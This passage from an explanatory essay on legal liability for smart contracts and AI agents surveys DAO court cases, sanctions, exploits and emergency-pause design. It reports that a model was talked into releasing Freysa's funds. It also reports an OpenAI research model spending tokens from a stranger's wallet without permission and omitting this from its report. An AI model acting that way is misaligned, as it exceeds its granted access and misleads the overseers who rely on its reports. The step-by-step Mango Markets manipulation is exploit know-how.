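The rules forbid owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can use another wallet. On Base, 1,000 fake ratings would typically cost $2.70. Reviewers do not have to prove that they paid for anything. An owner can also transfer a registered identity, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good ratings without having earned them.

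Xiong and colleagues had to infer from patterns of activity which reviewers were fake, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, a shop would have little reason to trust these ratings. The ledger reliably records which address left each rating, but not whether a real customer was behind it.

#### Failures so far

In November 2024 the developers of an AI agent called Freysa told it never to release the money in its wallet and invited people to pay for a chance to persuade it. After 481 failed attempts, someone convinced the model that its function for sending money was for receiving it. Freysa then sent the winner about $47,000. The loss was part of a game, but a limit in the wallet's code would have prevented it.

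Limits on an agent's own wallet cannot stop it from spending from someone else's. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI had to get a trading app running on a test version of Ethereum. It had no funded wallet and no permission to spend any funds. After failing to get free test tokens, it wrote a program to check 362 addresses whose recovery phrases, the words that unlock a wallet, were public. It found one with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees.

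The tokens were worth almost nothing. The model's internal logs show that it considered whether it had permission to spend them and decided that the public phrase and the lack of cash value made the spending acceptable. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only in an audit on 25 September. OpenAI considers the model's reasoning the main risk, because the model relied on its own view of the harm when only the account's owner could give permission.

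The network accepted the payment as valid because the model had the right key. A session key with a strict cap would not have stopped it, because the cap would have applied to the model's own wallet and the model spent from someone else's. OpenAI had to restrict the model itself to prevent this. Models in such tests now face stronger barriers to going online, and a monitoring system alerts security staff if a model gets through.

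## Responsibility for smart contracts

When an AI agent makes a costly mistake, the principal can complain to the agent's provider. A smart contract may have no provider, because its developers can publish it and have no further involvement. Several groups could still be held responsible for what it does.

| Role | What they control | What they usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The code before release, and nothing afterwards without a key | How it should work, and any flaws they found in testing |
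| Deployer (whoever puts it on the blockchain) | Which version runs, its settings, and who gets a key | Who can change it |
| Holder of an upgrade key | Can replace or pause the code, and sometimes move the money | Reports of flaws and of attacks in progress |
| Voter with governance tokens | A share of decisions about the contract | What a proposal says, though few voters read its code |
| Website operator | What most users see, but not direct calls to the contract | Visitors' addresses, and sometimes their locations |
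| User | Their own transactions and approvals | Their own purpose, but often little about the code |

A small team often starts out with several of these roles and later hands some of its powers to token holders. Most of the legal disputes are about how much responsibility comes with each power, and whether that responsibility ends when someone gives the power up.

### Voters as members of an association

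Ooki DAO ran a trading platform on Ethereum where people could bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Judge William Orrick of the federal district court for Northern California set out its history in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). A company called bZeroX ran the platform until August 2021. It held administrator keys that let it update the code, pause trading and direct funds to users. It then transferred control to the DAO, whose token holders voted on how to use those powers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such bets, alleged that the founders expected the change to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

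The CFTC sued the DAO itself, and nobody came to court to defend it. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer's explanation that anyone who appeared would have shown they were a member and might then have become personally liable. Because there was no defence, Judge Orrick assumed the CFTC's facts were true. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which the statute treats as a person, and ordered it to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. He also ordered its website to be closed. The contracts remained on Ethereum, but he thought closing the website might be the only way to give his order any effect.

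The judgment did not settle which people had to pay. In its 2022 settlement with the founders, the CFTC had defined the association as the token holders who vote. The law firm Skadden (2022) notes that, on the agency's reasoning, any vote could make a person liable, whatever it was about. Someone with a few tokens could be liable for voting for a safety check, even though a holder of a million tokens who never voted would not be. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the CFTC's order, objecting that it rested on two contract disputes and a tort case, all between private parties under state law. Making voters liable also gives careful people a reason to stop voting, which is a strong practical argument against the rule.

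The same platform had already lost about $55 million in November 2021, after a thief tricked one of its developers into revealing private keys. The thief emptied contracts on two other blockchains, where the developer's keys still worked, but could not touch the Ethereum contracts, which the DAO already controlled by vote. Users sued the DAO's members for negligence. The law firm Proskauer reports that in March 2023 a judge in San Diego let the claim proceed, on the basis that members might be partners who were each liable for the whole loss. The voting control that protected the Ethereum contracts also exposed the members to this claim over losses on the other two blockchains.

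### Partners in Lido

Lido collects people's ether and stakes it, locking it up as collateral to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's governance tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. His complaint alleges that Lido stakes more than $30 billion and keeps 5% of the rewards, or about $50 million a year. One of Lido's founders lives in Cyprus, another lives on a remote Australian island, and the third's whereabouts are unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four large investors.

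In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a company called Dolphin argued on Lido's behalf that Lido was autonomous software that nobody could sue. Chhabria (2024) rejected this argument because Lido allegedly had a treasury, made decisions by vote and employed more than 70 people, and called these "the actions of an entity run by people". Under Californian law, two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they don't intend to. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts, but a partner who pays them can try to recover the other partners' shares.

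| Investor | What Samuels alleged | Can the claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million tokens and guided Lido's development | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million worth and said it would take part in governance | Yes |
| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million worth, then voted to sell itself more | Yes, though it was a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | Bought an unknown number and did nothing else | No |

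Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, warned that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable, The Defiant reports. His firm is a defendant in the case. The ruling does not go that far, because Chhabria relied on whether an investor could meaningfully take part in running the business, which he inferred partly from the size of its stake. But Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, finds it hard to see how a court would distinguish these investors from smaller holders who also vote.

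DL News points out that the decision only lets the case continue. The investors can still try to show that they were not partners. If they fail, large holders will have good reason to put their organisations into a legal form that limits their liability.

### Contracts that nobody can change

Some people can change how Lido works, but Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, had contracts that no one could control. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a pool with many others. The user later withdraws it to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In May 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the main pools.

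The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022. Its users included Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group that had laundered $455 million through it. Six other users sued. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) notes that the service had both changeable and unchangeable contracts, and that the case concerned only the unchangeable ones.

The sanctions law allowed the government to block foreigners' property. In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody can own them. An owner can normally keep others out, but even the developers could not stop a stranger from using these contracts. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) adds that the contracts did not meet the Treasury's own definitions of property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, according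 to the law firm Willkie (2025).

The ruling interprets one statute, which Congress could amend. It does not give general immunity to software without an owner, and the court did not decide whether the people involved with the pools had committed crimes.

### The developer's liability

In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, who helped create Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on the other two charges listed on the verdict form from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), which were conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted of knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds* (2025) says that the business moved more than $1 billion in dirty money.

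Storm argued in his defence that he never held customers' money and could not stop anyone from using the pools. Prosecutors pointed to what he and his colleagues ran, including the website through which many people reached the pools. The website began blocking sanctioned addresses in April 2022, but a thief could avoid this by first moving the money to a new address or by calling the contract directly. Storm therefore had some control, though probably much less than a bank has over its transfers.

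Roman Storm's lawyers later relied on a Supreme Court ruling about Cox, an internet provider sued over its customers' copyright infringement. Prosecutors replied that the ruling did not apply, partly because, they said, Storm had taken no meaningful steps to curb illegal use (The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026)). They want to retry him on the two unresolved charges. On 25 August 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, while Storm's request for an acquittal was still pending (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026)). A Dutch court convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024, and he appealed.

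Failla had been much more sympathetic to developers in a civil case. People who had bought fraudulent tokens on Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, sued its makers, and in 2023 she dismissed the claim. She thought it made no sense to hold developers of general-purpose code liable for a stranger's fraud. The two cases are compatible if responsibility depends on knowledge and continued involvement. A developer who publishes a tool and leaves is in a different position from one who learns that thieves rely on the service and keeps running and profiting from part of it.

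### A duty to repair

Storm's case is about whether a developer should have prevented misuse. *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, an English case, raised the possibility that developers must also help owners who lose access to their assets. Tulip, Craig Wright's company, said hackers had wiped the keys to about 111,000 bitcoins from his computer. It asked the courts to make a group of bitcoin developers change the software so that Tulip could move the coins without the keys.

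The High Court threw out the claim in 2022, but the Court of Appeal allowed it to proceed in February 2023. Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, thought it arguable that developers owe owners a duty. He reasoned that if a small group decides what goes into the software, the owners have in a realistic sense entrusted their property to that group. The developers argued that they were a changing group of volunteers, and that the people running the network's computers could refuse any update.

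A duty of this kind could protect one owner but put everyone else's coins at risk, because developers who can reassign coins without a key could also reassign them to a fraudster with convincing papers. In 2024 another English judge found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale to support his claim to have invented bitcoin. Tulip then dropped its case, so no court decided whether the duty exists. The episode suggests that if the duty exists, developers should have to reassign coins only when a court orders it after testing the evidence of ownership.

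### Taking what the code allows

Mango Markets was a platform for borrowing and trading on the Solana blockchain, with its own token, MNGO. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from it in four steps:

1. He opened two accounts and used them to trade with each other, so that one held a bet on a rise in the price of more than 400 million MNGO.
2. He bought MNGO on other exchanges, whose prices Mango's software used. The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour.
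3. The software counted the paper profit on his bet as collateral. On 400 million tokens, a rise from 4 to 50 cents would be worth $184 million.
4. He borrowed other customers' assets against it and withdrew them. The price of MNGO then collapsed, and so did the value of the collateral.

Eisenberg publicly announced what he had done and returned about $67 million after token holders voted not to pursue him. The vote could not bind prosecutors, who charged him that December. His lawyers called his actions a "successful, legal trading strategy" that the platform permitted, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud (using electronic communications to obtain money by deception).

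Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors had to show that Eisenberg had lied. They argued that by "borrowing" he had implied that he would repay and that his collateral was sound. Subramanian found too little evidence of a false statement, because Mango had published no rule against manipulation and no requirement to repay. He threw out the other two convictions because Eisenberg had been in Puerto Rico and the trades had too little connection with New York.

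| Issue | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Did he deceive Mango? | Acquitted, but prosecutors have appealed |
| Did he illegally manipulate prices? | Still open, because the government could charge him again |
| Must he return the rest of the money? | A matter for civil courts |
| Is an act lawful whenever the code permits it? | The ruling set no such rule |

Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that new charges are possible. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports the prosecutors' view that the judge "ignored critical evidence". WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge took Mango's design into account when he considered what Eisenberg did on Mango, but not when he considered the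 purchases on other exchanges, which he assessed by their effect on the wider market.

Eisenberg's argument therefore succeeded only in a narrow form. If a platform gives its users no rules except the code, it is hard to prove that someone who used the code deceived the platform. The case resembles the attack on The DAO, where the code also allowed every step, and *Quoine v B2C2*, where the exchange's written terms helped B2C2 keep its windfall. A platform could protect itself by stating that users must repay loans and may not manipulate prices, but it might still struggle to enforce those terms against someone who called the contract directly and never saw the website.

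### Legal wrappers

A legal wrapper is a company or association that people form around a DAO so that the DAO can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Goldman recommends forming a legal entity, and Chhabria notes that partners can choose a form that limits their liability.

Wyoming passed a statute for this purpose in 2024. It lets groups of at least 100 people form a "decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association". Members are not liable for the association's debts merely because they belong to it or vote. The association may earn money and pay people for their work, including work on governance, but it cannot distribute profits to members as dividends. Lido would probably not qualify if it planned, as alleged, to share its revenue among token holders. Uniswap's token holders voted to form such an association in 2025. California considered a similar law for decentralised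 nonprofits, but the bill failed in the legislature, according to the National Law Review.

A wrapper would have let somebody defend Ooki without risking their own savings, but it would not have made the platform legal. Wrappers also protect members more than victims. If thieves empty a contract and the association owns $100,000, limited liability leaves users with nearly all of the loss. A legislature could require associations that control large sums to hold reserves or insurance in return for protecting their members.

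### Emergency stops

Some contracts have a key that can pause them during an attack, and others have one that can replace the code. The case for such keys depends on how often they would prevent a loss and how often someone would steal or abuse them. Suppose a contract holds $10 million and has a 3% chance each year of losing it all to an attacker who finds a flaw. Either kind of key would let its holder stop four in five such attacks, but a key that can replace the code also has a 1% chance each year of reaching someone who would misuse it.

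| Design | Expected yearly loss from flaws | Expected yearly loss from the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Key that can replace the code | $60,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Key that can only pause | $60,000 | The cost of wrongful pauses | $60,000 plus that cost |

The key that can replace the code is worthwhile here only if the chance of theft or abuse is below 2.4%, which is four-fifths of 3%. A key that can only pause the contract looks much better because a thief cannot use it to take the money. But pausing does not repair the flaw, and a malicious or careless keyholder could lock up everyone's assets. Designers can let users withdraw during a pause, if the flaw does not affect withdrawals, or make the pause end automatically after a few days.

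Developers can also let their power to pause a contract expire. Balancer, a trading service, did this with some of its pools. When thieves exploited a rounding error in November 2025 and took more than $100 million, some newer pools could still be paused, but the period for pausing many older ones had ended. Requiring a vote for every change can also prevent a quick response. In 2021 an error in an upgrade to Compound, a lending service, caused it to give away tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. Its developers had a fix, but under the rules it could not take effect for about a week.

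The European Union's Data Act requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to have a way to be stopped, though the European Commission proposed dropping that requirement in November 2025. For contracts that hold money, insurers could require a pause key. At a 3% yearly risk of total loss, a fair premium on $10 million would be $300,000 without a key and $60,000 with a key that can only pause the contract. Insurance is harder to provide when many contracts share the same code, because one flaw can produce claims from all of them at once.

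### Duties that follow control

A key holder can act during an attack, so victims will ask why the holder did not. In Ooki's case, the token holders' control of the keys was central to the finding that they ran the platform. A rule that ties duties to actual control would spare passive holders of a few tokens and put most of the burden on people who can pause or repair the contract or move its assets. The website's operator would be responsible for what the site shows and whom it admits, but not for direct calls to the contract.

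This seems fairer than making every voter liable, but it rewards developers for destroying their keys, which frees them from a continuing duty and deprives users of the chance of a repair. In the example above, giving up the pause-only key would raise the expected loss from flaws by $240,000 a year.

The rule could avoid this by treating the release of an unalterable contract as an exercise of control and holding the deployer responsible for it. Like the driver who knows they have epilepsy, a deployer cannot intervene later but can decide beforehand whether to take the risk. They could commission an independent review, cap deposits for the first few months and keep a pause key until the code has a good record. If they did all this and a flaw still appeared years later, it would be hard to blame them, and users would need insurance to recover their losses.

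The provider of an AI agent can rarely argue that it has no control, because it can usually change the model, tighten the limits, suspend an account and read the logs. That makes it closer to bZeroX, which held administrator keys, than to the developers of Tornado Cash's pools. Dolphin's claim that Lido was just software resembles Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, and it failed for a similar reason, namely that people were running the service.

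A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up much of this control because it cannot recall the copies. But unlike an unalterable contract, which nobody can switch off, each copy needs somebody to run it who can also switch it off, so even with these models there is normally an operator who could have stopped the agent.
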